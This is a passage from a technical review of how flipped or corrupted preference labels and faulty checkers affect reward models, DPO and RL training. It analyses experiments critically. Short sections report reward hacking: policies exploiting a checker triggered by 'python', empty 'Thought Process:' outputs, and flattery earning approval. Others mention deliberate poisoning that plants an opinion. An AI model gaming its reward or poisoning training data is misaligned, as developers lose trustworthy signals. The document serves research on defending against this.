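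The figure of 200 flips is also a minimum because the flips must cancel the gradient in direction as well as length, and the pairs in the dataset may not allow that. An attacker may need far more than 200 flips, or may be unable to reach the target at all. Deciding whether any set of flips would work is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

### How the cases compare

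| Case | Labels changed | Pattern | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | About 2,000 examples, 3% | The worst answers became winners | Staff read the critiques beside the top scores |
| Reversed sign, 2019 | None, but training reversed every score | Complete reversal | Researchers saw the output after the run |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | None | Ratings favoured flattery | Users complained after release |
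| Best-of-Venom | None altered; 1% and 4.6% added | Every added pair served one opinion | The researchers had planted the pairs |

The number of changed labels doesn't predict the damage well. The accident with the most extreme result changed no labels. If UltraFeedback's 3% had been random flips, an answer that GPT-4 preferred 90% of the time would have appeared in the data as preferred 87.6% of the time, a trivial loss. (The next section covers experiments with much higher rates of random flips.) The real errors all promoted answers that GPT-4 had rated at the bottom, including some that hadn't attempted the task. Argilla also noticed that the chosen answers with the highest overall scores tended to come from weaker models.

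In all three accidents, people found the fault by reading text, and they could recognise it because it was obvious: an empty answer with a perfect score, obscenity after an innocent sentence, gushing praise for an ordinary question. A planted opinion about a soft drink is much harder to notice because it is fluent and on topic, and the dataset contains no critique to contradict the label.

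## Reward models trained on deliberately swapped labels

To measure how the harm grows with the number of wrong labels, researchers flip a known share of labels on purpose and retrain the same reward model at each share. An accident like the one in UltraFeedback shows only the effect of one pattern of errors on one dataset. When Wu flipped labels in HH-RLHF, the average reward margin halved at a flip rate of about 16% for one model and 33% for another, but accuracy fell much more slowly.

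In the abstract, Wu calls pairwise accuracy "virtually unchanged" over this range. That is roughly fair with 16% of labels swapped, but at 30% the smaller model had lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

### Fifty-six training runs

Wu made five versions of the HH-RLHF training set, which has 160,800 pairs, by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" answers in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. In two further versions, Wu swapped the labels on 30% of the pairs but selected those pairs instead of drawing them at random. Every trained model then ranked the answers in the same 8,552 test pairs, whose labels Wu did not change.

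The smaller reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base, an 86-million-parameter network built for classifying text. The larger was Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model that generates text. Wu trained DeBERTa five times and Gemma three times on each version of the data, with a different random seed each time, for a total of 56 models. Wu trained each model for one pass through the data.

To find where the margin halved, Wu fitted an S-shaped curve to the average margins on the test pairs. The margin halved with 16.3% of labels flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.4 and 3.2 points. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more flips, and notes that production reward models often have 7 to 70 billion parameters. Two models are too few to show this, especially as these two also differ in architecture, pretraining and learning rate.

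### How much accuracy the flips cost

Wu tabulates the accuracy losses for DeBERTa. The last column gives each loss as a share of the 17.4 points the model lost when 50% of the labels were swapped. At that level, the labels carry no information, and accuracy fell to chance.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost | Share of the advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% |
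| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

The clean model agreed with the annotators on about two thirds of the test pairs, which is about 17 points better than the half it would have got by guessing. A loss of 4.5 points is therefore about a quarter of its lead over guessing. Measuring the loss as a share of that lead also corrects for random mistakes in the test labels. If 15% of the labels were wrong at random, every model's lead would look 30% smaller than it really was, but the ratio between two leads would stay the same.

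DeBERTa's margin halved at a flip rate of 16.3%. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives an accuracy loss of about 1.9 points at that rate, or 11% of the advantage. Wu is therefore right that the margin shrinks much faster than accuracy, but "virtually unchanged" is too strong a description of accuracy for flip rates of up to a third.

A developer might still miss a loss of 4.5 points, because they usually have no model trained on clean labels to compare with. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained standard reward models from two versions of Gemma on 40,000 pairs from the same dataset, and the models reached 68.8% and 74.5% accuracy. That 5.7-point gap between base models could easily hide the effect of the flipped labels.

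Wu's clean test set also makes the problem look less noticeable than it often would be. Developers usually test on held-out preference data of their own, and whatever flipped the training labels has probably flipped the test labels too. If a model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy on a test set with flip rate s is s + (1 − 2s)a. At 30% flips, DeBERTa's accuracy of about 62% would be measured as 55%. The drop from the clean model's 66% on clean data would then be 11 points instead of 4.5. The developer would see a poor score but could attribute it to difficult data.

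The drop in accuracy also understates how many individual rankings change. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean model. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. At 30% flips, 20.4% of the rankings changed. Some rankings would differ between any two training runs, even on clean labels, but Wu does not report how many.

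### Why the margin shrinks first

Random flips pull every recorded preference towards 50%. With flip rate s, a true preference p appears in the data as

s + (1 − 2s)p

A flip rate below one half never changes which answer is preferred more often, so a reward model that fits the labels perfectly would lose no accuracy. Its margin would shrink, however, as in the flight example.

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses the same model of flips to estimate an unknown flip rate and states that the rate can be identified only if it is below one half. From the labels alone, a file with 30% flips looks the same as a file recording the opposite preferences with 70% flips.

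Real models lose accuracy when labels are flipped because they learn from a limited number of labels. Flips shrink the true margin between two responses, which makes it easier for chance errors to overturn. For preferences near 50%, a dataset with flip rate s holds about as much information as a clean one (1 − 2s)² times the size. At 30% flips that factor is 0.16, so Wu's 160,800 labels held at most about as much information as 26,000 clean ones. Strong preferences lose even more information, since a few flips make 95% and 99% harder to tell apart.

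Accuracy holds up because reward models gain slowly from extra data. Duan and colleagues used ten times as many clean pairs and gained only two or three points:

| Labels used for training | Older Gemma (2B) | Newer Gemma (2-2B) |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000, clean | 68.8% | 74.5% |
| 40,000, 25% flipped | 66.0% | 71.2% |
| 400,000, clean | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 400,000, 25% flipped | 69.5% | 74.5% |

With a quarter of the labels flipped, the newer model trained on 400,000 pairs was exactly as accurate as when it was trained on 40,000 clean ones, and the older model only slightly exceeded its own 40,000-pair result. The formula predicts that those 400,000 pairs would be equivalent to up to 100,000 clean ones. The flips lowered these models' accuracy by 2.1 to 3.3 points, about the same effect as discarding nine pairs out of ten.

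Confidence falls along with the margin. In Wu's clean runs, 39% of the test predictions were both correct and highly confident, but with 50% of the labels flipped, almost none were. Confident mistakes did not become more common. As the formula predicts, the models lost confidence but did not learn the opposite preferences.

### Why 32.6% is too high

The same formula gives the flip rate at which an ideal model's margin should halve. This calculation is not in Wu's paper. At s = 25%, every preference moves exactly halfway to 50%, and that removes at least half of the margin:

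| True preference | Margin, no flips | Margin, 25% flipped | Flip rate that halves the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 24.7% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.51 | 23.2% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.85 | 18.8% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.07 | 8.3% |

For a clean margin m, the halving point is (1 − t²) / 4, where t = tanh(m/4). It never exceeds 25%, and it falls as preferences get stronger. The same limit applies to the average margin over a test set, because flipping 25% of the labels removes at least half of each pair's margin.

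DeBERTa's 16.3% is within the limit. It would fit an ideal model whose margin came mostly from pairs with a preference of around 94%. Such a model could have an accuracy of only two thirds if about four pairs in ten were that clear and the rest were toss-ups. The clean model may also have been overconfident, in which case the flips would have removed some excess margin. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found signs of this on UltraFeedback, where flipping 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) from 0.183 to 0.086.

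Gemma's 32.6% is above the 25% limit, so Gemma did not behave like an ideal model. The gap is more than two standard deviations, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain it.

The estimate is somewhat doubtful because it falls between flip rates of 30% and 50%, where Wu trained no models, and so depends on the fitted curve's assumed S shape. The formula predicts that the margin falls in a straight line for weak preferences and fastest at the start for strong ones, and that it reaches zero at 50%, which Wu's curve never quite does. But the choice of curve can't explain the whole discrepancy, because fitting the same curve to a perfectly straight decline at Wu's five flip rates gives a halving point of about 25%.

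Incomplete training is another possible explanation, since one pass through the data may not be enough for the margins to reach their ideal size. In the simplest case, this doesn't explain the result either. At the start of training, when all margins are zero, the average push on a pair is proportional to 1 − 2s, so a 25% flip rate halves the push and therefore the early margin. However, the optimisers commonly used for language models, such as Adam, rescale each step according to the recent size of the gradients. Halving the push therefore need not halve the step, and a partly trained model could keep more than half of its margin at a 25% flip rate. This is the most plausible explanation here, but testing it would require runs with longer training and flip rates of 35% to 45%.

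Wrong labels already in HH-RLHF can't explain the figure, because the 25% limit applies to whatever preferences the unaltered file records. They do affect how to interpret the halving points. Wu takes the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators to imply that 10% to 15% of the original labels are noise, and adds the deliberate flips to that. But random flips also correct some of the labels that were already wrong. If 12.5% were wrong to begin with, flipping 16.3% of all labels at random would bring the total to about 25%, not 29%.

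The 10% to 15% figure is little more than a guess. If all disagreement came from random errors, and researchers and annotators made them equally often, 63% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 24% of the time. If all of it reflected sincere differences in preference, there would be no errors. Wu's Prolific workers agreed with the HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for mislabeled data, on several preference datasets, and it flagged 39% of HH-RLHF as possibly wrong, compared with 6% of UltraFeedback. The 39% is not a flip rate, because Cleanlab apparently treated each answer as a separate item. It checked 321,600 samples, twice the number of training pairs. Used this way, it may well flag the label of a poor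 answer that won its comparison only because the other answer was worse.

### The pull of longer answers

As the flip rate rose, the models' scores followed the length of the answers more closely. Wu writes that the correlation between length and score grew from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 at 50% flips, but these are two different statistics. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely length and score follow a straight line, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order. The Pearson correlation was 0.22 at both 10% and 20% flips, 0.29 at 30%, and 0.15 at 50%.

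The rise up to 30% is real but needs explaining, because random flips weaken the evidence for every trait equally. If annotators somewhat prefer longer answers and strongly prefer accurate ones, flips shrink both preferences by the same factor. The rise probably occurs because some traits take more examples to learn than others. Length is a simple property that varies in nearly every pair, so the equivalent of 26,000 labels is more than enough to learn it. Judging accuracy takes many more examples, so a model with less usable data would lose that ability first.

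At 50% flips this explanation no longer works, because the labels favour long and short answers equally, leaving no length preference to learn. Wu describes the result as a model "trained on pure noise" that orders its scores by length. That ordering must have another source, perhaps the way the pretrained network represents long texts. Because the scores had shrunk close to zero, very small differences were enough to set the order. The ordering by length may also explain why these models disagreed with the clean model on only 43.7% of pairs, when two unrelated rankings would differ on half.

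Reward models also rely on length when trained on unaltered labels. Duan and colleagues tested their standard model on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The Pearson correlation between length and score was 0.49, far higher than in any of Wu's runs. The test sets are too different for a direct comparison, but swapping labels seems to worsen an existing weakness more than it creates a new one.

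### Flipping the close calls

In the two targeted versions of the dataset, Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the highest margins in one and the 30% with the lowest in the other. Flipping the high-margin pairs left the signal largely intact, whereas flipping the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed it in both architectures. For DeBERTa, the high-margin flips changed 23% of the test rankings. The low-margin flips changed 40%, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random.

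The result that flips on weak preferences do the most damage matters for Wu's whole argument, because people tend to miss swaps when their preference is weak. If it holds, unnoticed swaps would be much worse than random errors. But it is the reverse of what Bradley-Terry training should produce.

For the test pairs, Wu defines the margin as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, which is negative when the model disagrees with the label. For the targeted flips, Wu does not specify which model scored the training pairs or whether the ranking of those pairs kept the minus signs.

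If Wu ignored the signs of the margins, the low-margin pairs were near ties, and flipping them should have done little. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs whose answers differ in directness, annotators prefer the more direct answer 95% of the time in 30 pairs, 70% of the time in 40, and half the time in the last 30, so 71.5% of the labels favour directness. Flipping the 30 evenly split pairs doesn't change that share. Flipping the 30 clearest pairs cuts it to 44.5%, and the model would learn to prefer less direct answers.

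If Wu kept the signs of the margins, the low-margin pairs were the ones where the model scored the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. A model with an accuracy of about two thirds ranks roughly a third of pairs opposite to their labels, so the lowest 30% would consist almost entirely of such pairs. Flipping their labels would make the data more consistent with what the model had already learned, so its margins should have grown.

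Other researchers have deliberately flipped labels like these to repair a dataset. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength harmed the reward model, and that flipping their labels improved its performance. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) start with labels from a language-model judge. They treat a strongly negative margin as a sign that a label is wrong, and reverse such labels without asking an annotator. People also relabel 6% to 7% of the pairs, so the method's good results don't show the effect of the reversals alone.

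Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute most to what a reward model learns. A correct label does push the margin more on a near tie than on a clear pair, but flipping a label changes that push by the same amount at any margin, so a flipped close call gets no extra weight. The robustness certificate for DPO relies on the same fact about flipped labels.

If the code had sorted the pairs in the wrong order, so that the supposedly low-margin runs flipped the clearest pairs, the results would look just like Wu's. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, and an unusual way of measuring the margin could explain the results instead. Wu offers the code and model weights on request, so this should be easy to check. Until someone does, the experiment is weak evidence that labeling mistakes on low-margin pairs are especially harmful.

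A result in *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu and colleagues, also points the other way. They flipped labels in two datasets at rates that varied from pair to pair, trained policies on the data, and measured how often each policy's implicit reward ranked the chosen answer higher. This accuracy fell sharply as flips increased, and it fell faster on HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF, than on UltraFeedback. They attribute the faster drop to the wider gap between chosen and rejected answers in HH_Golden, which would mean that flips did more harm where the preferences were clearer.

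### Flipped labels and random labels

Accuracy also falls slowly at first in other experiments, but how slowly varies. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* concludes that accuracy is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. Its main measure, the percentage of peak accuracy that a model keeps with 30% of labels flipped, makes losses look small. A model that falls from 70% to 66.5% keeps 95% of its accuracy but loses 17.5% of its advantage over guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

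The loss also depends on the test. In the runs by Duan and colleagues with 25% flips, the models lost between 8% and 15% of their advantage on pairs like those they had trained on. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models, the newer Gemma trained on 40,000 pairs fell from 75.7% to 67.5%, losing about a third of its advantage. Nearly all of this drop came from reasoning, where its score fell from 75.0% to 53.0%, and safety, where it fell from 80.9% to 72.4%. Its score on ordinary chat barely changed. With 400,000 training pairs, the overall loss was only 1.1 points.

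Noise percentages from different papers are hard to compare because some researchers flip labels and others replace them at random. A random label is right half the time, so replacing 50% of labels has the same effect as flipping 25% of them.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, where annotators rate how much better one answer is than another on a scale from −3 to 3. Their training loss uses the whole scale by learning which range of margins goes with each rating. They replaced some ratings with one of the seven values chosen at random, so a replaced rating favors the wrong answer three times in seven and is a tie one time in seven.

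| Ratings replaced | Winners reversed | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench accuracy | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | – |
| 25% | 11% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 21% | 25% | 75.7% | 25% |
| 75% | 32% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 35% |
| 100% | 43% | 50% | 53.2% | 91% |

Expressed as flip rates, Llama's losses are close to DeBERTa's, even though Llama is about ninety times larger. Llama lost a quarter of its advantage at a flip rate equivalent to 25%, and DeBERTa lost that much at 30%. This is little evidence that larger models tolerate many more flips, though HelpSteer2 has fewer than 10,000 training pairs, and errors do more harm in a small dataset. Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance at 25% replacement as matching the clean baseline. It matched on a second benchmark, RM-Bench (65.5% against 65.4%), but was 3.9 points lower on RewardBench.

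They also tested a milder error, moving ratings one step up or down at random. Even when they moved every rating, RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%. They credit the learned ranges with absorbing the annotators' systematic bias, but the moves were equally likely in either direction, so they did not create a systematic bias. A simpler explanation is that the moves mostly averaged out and that a one-step move can't reverse a winner. It can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but getting from 1 to −1 takes two steps. The experiment shows that reward models cope well with imprecise ratings, which is a much weaker result than showing that they cope with wrong ones.

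The results at intermediate levels of this milder error ranged from 80.8% to 82.9% with no clear trend. This suggests that training runs can differ by a few points for reasons unrelated to the labels, so the 3.9-point drop at 25% replacement is weak evidence by itself. The drops at 50% and above are too large for this variation to explain.

Accuracy can also change little while the trained policy gets noticeably worse. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared ordinary DPO policies trained on flipped labels with one trained on clean labels. As the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, accuracy on clean preference pairs fell only slightly, but the win rate against the clean-label policy fell from 45.9% to 34.5%.

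## What corrupted feedback does to the trained model

Flipped labels shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores long before they change most of its rankings. A developer who uses the scores only to pick the best of several answers needs just the right order, but reinforcement learning and DPO also respond to the size of the gaps. In two 2026 tests of DPO, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the policy's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, by 15 to 17 points. Models trained on problems with checkable answers have sometimes tolerated 70% wrong labels and sometimes collapsed at 30%.

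### When the size of a score matters

In best-of-N, a model generates N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Halving every score doesn't change which answer it keeps.

RLHF is different because it weighs the score against a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and the penalty's weight, β, is 1. A score gap of 2 makes the higher-scoring answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, while a gap of 1 makes it only about 2.7 times as likely. Keeping the gap at 2 but raising β to 2 also gives 2.7, because only the score divided by β matters. Halving the scores therefore has the same effect as doubling β, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

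As in the flight example, randomly flipping about 20% of the preference labels would roughly halve such a gap in an ideal reward model and shrink a DPO policy's margin in the same way.

Random flips shrink large margins more than small ones, so the policy will give too little weight to the clearest preferences. A developer could undo a uniform shrinkage by halving β, and many training setups already rescale the scores to a standard spread, but rescaling can't undo this uneven shrinkage.

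Compressed scores can also slow training down. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model scores the answers a policy is likely to write. They proved that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3)

Halving every score quarters the variance, which raises this minimum by a factor of about 1.6.

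One experiment tested this idea by treating a high-quality reward model as the truth and making a copy that ranked every pair correctly but scored the answers closer together. Even with all scores on a common scale, a small language model improved more slowly when trained with this copy than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of its answer pairs correctly. The less accurate reward models may lose this advantage over longer training, because true quality levels off sooner with them and can fall. Flipped labels both compress the scores and put some pairs in the wrong order.

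### Wu's best-of-N test

Wu tested how flipped labels affect answer selection. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small Google model, wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. Each corrupted reward model then selected the answer it scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. A "gold" reward model, trained on unaltered labels, scored the selected answers.

With clean labels, selection raised the gold score by 0.335. With 50% of labels flipped, the gain was effectively zero, so choosing the top answer was no better than choosing at random. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from.

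The result at 50% follows from the design, since labels flipped at that rate carry no information. The rising scores are also unavoidable with any scorer, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average higher than the highest of 8. For random numbers from a bell curve, the highest of 64 averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Wu calls this an "illusion of optimization", which is a fair warning to anyone who watches only the reward model's score.

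The results at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30% are the informative ones, but Wu only plots them and describes a progressive loss, without giving figures in the text. The loss can be roughly estimated from how often the corrupted models ranked test pairs differently from the clean one. If scores follow a bell curve and two models agree on a share q of pairs, their scores have a correlation of sin(π(q − ½)), and best-of-N keeps that fraction of the gain. For DeBERTa, the smaller of Wu's reward models, this gives 94% of the gain at 10% flips and 80% at 30%. The same method gives 20% at 50% flips, where Wu found no gain, so the estimates are probably somewhat too high.

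The gold scorer also limits the test, because it was a reward model that agreed with human annotators on only about two thirds of pairs, and no person judged the selected answers. If the same model selected the answers in the clean condition, the gain of 0.335 measures only how much higher it scored its own selections than random answers. The gain is also small. On the Bradley-Terry scale, it means someone would prefer the selected answer to a random one about 58% of the time.

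Best-of-N selection also doesn't change the model that writes the answers. Wu acknowledges that it is a simplified substitute for full training and argues that it understates the harm. That is plausible, because training can move a policy much further from its starting point. Best-of-64 shifts the distribution of answers by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2. The reinforcement-learning curves in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) usually run to a divergence of 150, and some of them are for reward models trained with 25% label noise.

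### Full training on flipped labels

An early systematic study found that model performance dropped steeply at high noise rates. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarise posts and hold conversations. A larger reward model supplied the correct labels, which they corrupted at rates up to 50%. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the pre-DPO model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

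The steep drop is roughly what we would expect from the loss of information. By the (1 − 2s)² rule for close comparisons, flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the equivalent clean dataset by a factor of about six. Going from 30% to 40% shrinks it by another factor of four, as does going from 40% to 45%, and at 50% no information remains. If a policy improves slowly with extra data, most of the damage will come as the flip rate approaches 50%.

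Gao and colleagues also tried a larger β, which generally didn't help and sometimes hurt. That makes sense if noisy labels already keep the policy too close to its starting point. In another comparison, errors concentrated on close calls did about as much harm as random errors at the same rate. This is evidence against Wu's claim that flipping close calls is far more damaging, but it also doesn't support the theoretical expectation that such flips should be nearly harmless.

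Later studies measured ordinary DPO at the moderate flip rates that matter more in practice. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs. *TUR-DPO* (2026) tested policies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, trained on HH-RLHF. The table gives win rates in percent. (All three papers also propose corrections, which belong to the next sections.)

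| Test of ordinary DPO | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, against clean-label DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| *TUR-DPO*, maths problems | 58.7 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 42.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, helpfulness, against example answers | 86.0 | – | 83.5 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, harmlessness, against example answers | 71.0 | – | 69.5 | – |

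With 20% of labels flipped, the losses range from 1.5 to 11.1 points, partly because the policies are compared with different opponents. A policy that beats its opponent 86% of the time can get noticeably worse and still win most comparisons, whereas a policy compared with a version of itself trained on clean labels starts with no such lead. Converting the win rates to Bradley-Terry score differences corrects for this and gives losses of 0.34 for the Qwen model, 0.45 on the maths problems, 0.19 for helpfulness and 0.07 for harmlessness. The results still differ, but by less than the raw figures for helpfulness suggest.

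Even at 30% flips, DPO was probably better than no preference training. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) ran the benchmark that the Qwen experiment later reused. The Qwen model without preference training won 21.6% of its comparisons with a clean DPO policy there, compared with 34.5% for the policy trained on 30% flips. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the flips removed about half of DPO's benefit. The true share may be smaller, because the clean policy was trained for two passes through the data in the 34.5% comparison but only one in the 21.6% comparison. At the same flip rate, Wu's DeBERTa lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

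There are fewer clear measurements for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) added 15% label noise to a reward model's training data. The gold reward fell for every training algorithm tested, including ordinary PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard RLHF algorithm. In another of the paper's experiments, apparently without added noise, people rated a PPO policy as better after 79 steps but much worse after 158, while the reward model's score kept rising. Flipped labels are therefore not necessary for the score to rise while quality falls, and researchers need a clean-label control to attribute that pattern to them.

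### Wrong rewards on checkable tasks

When a program checks the answers, as in maths and coding, the reward can be wrong because of a wrong answer key, an incomplete test or a faulty checker. Many developers train on these rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes answers with positive results more likely.

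Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe how random errors weaken this signal. If a checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate b, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − a − b

When the false positive and false negative rates both equal s, J (one minus their sum) is 1 − 2s, the same factor as for flipped preference labels. A positive J should slow learning without reversing it. In one study, a Qwen model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on the maths benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although J was still 0.4.

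The effect of errors also depends on how they are grouped. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and inverted the test results at random. When they inverted the results for a whole group of answers at once, the average validation reward was within one point of the clean run at rates up to 20%, two points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2.9 points. When they instead inverted results for individual answers or individual tests, a rate of 10% lowered the best score by about four points.

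Inverting every reward in a group exactly reverses that group's training signal and leaves other groups untouched. If a share p of groups is inverted, the average signal is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. Errors in the rewards for single answers affect many more groups. At a 10% error rate, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one error. These errors do particular harm when all eight answers are correct. The rewards should then be equal and give no training signal, which remains true if all of them are inverted. But if only one reward is wrong, GRPO divides by the small spread in rewards, which produces a strong push against a correct answer.

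These errors were redrawn each time the model saw a problem. A wrong answer key repeats the same error on every pass, which is closer to a flipped label in a stored dataset. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models did nearly as well as with a clean key when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen models still improved on maths and science when 70% were wrong. Llama models got worse on those subjects at 50% and above, as did Qwen models on unfamiliar graph puzzles.

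Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, are more pessimistic. They inspected an earlier dataset whose answers were supposedly all wrong and found that at least 16% were right. After they removed those, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest left it 8 to 10 points less accurate than training on correct answers. The drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 with 100%. Training on random numbers as answers made the model less accurate than it was before training. Real mistakes did similar harm. They corrected 62% of a sample of 600 database questions, and models trained on the uncorrected version were 5 to 12 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

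### Why some models tolerate more

Some of the apparent tolerance of corrupted feedback has little to do with learning from the labels. Zhu and Kang found that training with entirely wrong answers worked about as well as rewarding the model only for putting its final answer in a box. The training seems to have drawn out an ability the Qwen model already had. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse.

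The test may have favoured Qwen, which had probably seen many of the problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain prior exposure explains, but a robustness result from this model and benchmark alone is weak evidence about other models.

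Rahman and colleagues argue that the tolerant models had learned to reason soundly before reinforcement learning began. Llama's training rewards hardly changed as the answer key got worse, which suggests that it memorised wrong answers as easily as right ones. Its written reasoning often failed to support its final answer, even when that answer was correct.

One experiment varied how a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was prepared before training it with 70% of the answer labels wrong. Some versions were first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and some on worked solutions with full reasoning. The version given both improved the most. Under wrong labels, the extra mathematical text seems to have mattered more than the worked solutions, although the paper's main claim is that the worked solutions are necessary. The worked solutions produced no meaningful gain without the extra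 text, while a version trained on that text and only final solutions still improved a little.

The effect of a feedback error also depends on whether the policy can learn to cause it. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. In another case, a language-model judge accepted empty phrases that sounded like the start of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

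One reason not to apply the encouraging results for random errors directly to RLHF is that a reward model trained on randomly flipped labels still gives the same answer the same score every time. A policy can therefore learn what the reward model overrates. In Wu's runs, scores followed length more closely as the flip rate rose to 30%, and a policy can easily learn to write longer answers. The GPT-4o update had a similar weakness without any flipped labels, because flattery reliably earned approval.

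*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out mathematically when training with a fixed, imperfect checker raises the reward while correctness falls. It also shows that what a developer observes during such training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers the checker accepts.

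## Training losses that allow for flipped labels

A developer who suspects that some preference labels are flipped can change the loss to allow for errors, without changing the dataset. The simplest losses require the developer to supply a flip rate, while later ones estimate during training which pairs are wrong. In tests with artificial flips, several of these methods recover much of the performance that plain DPO loses to them. But the labels alone don't show how many are wrong, so each method depends on an assumption about the errors. Some of the best results also seem to come from something other than correcting labels.

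### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies a general technique called label smoothing. If the developer believes that a share ε of the labels is flipped, the loss counts every pair partly in the recorded order and partly in reverse:

(1 − ε) × L(recorded order) + ε × L(reverse order)

Here L is the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(margin). When ε is 20%, the recorded order has a weight of 0.8 and the reverse order has a weight of 0.2. The combined loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 80%, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.4. Above that, training pushes the margin back down, so no single label can make the model very confident.

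Smoothing limits the damage from any one label, but it doesn't undo the flips. If one label in five is flipped in the flight example, plain DPO would learn a 74% preference for A instead of the true 90%. Smoothing at 20% mixes more reversed labels into the data, so the model would learn only 64%. In this respect smoothing resembles a larger β, which Gao and colleagues found generally didn't help with noisy labels.

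### A loss in which the flips cancel

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reverse order instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε) × L(recorded order) − ε × L(reverse order)] / (1 − 2ε)

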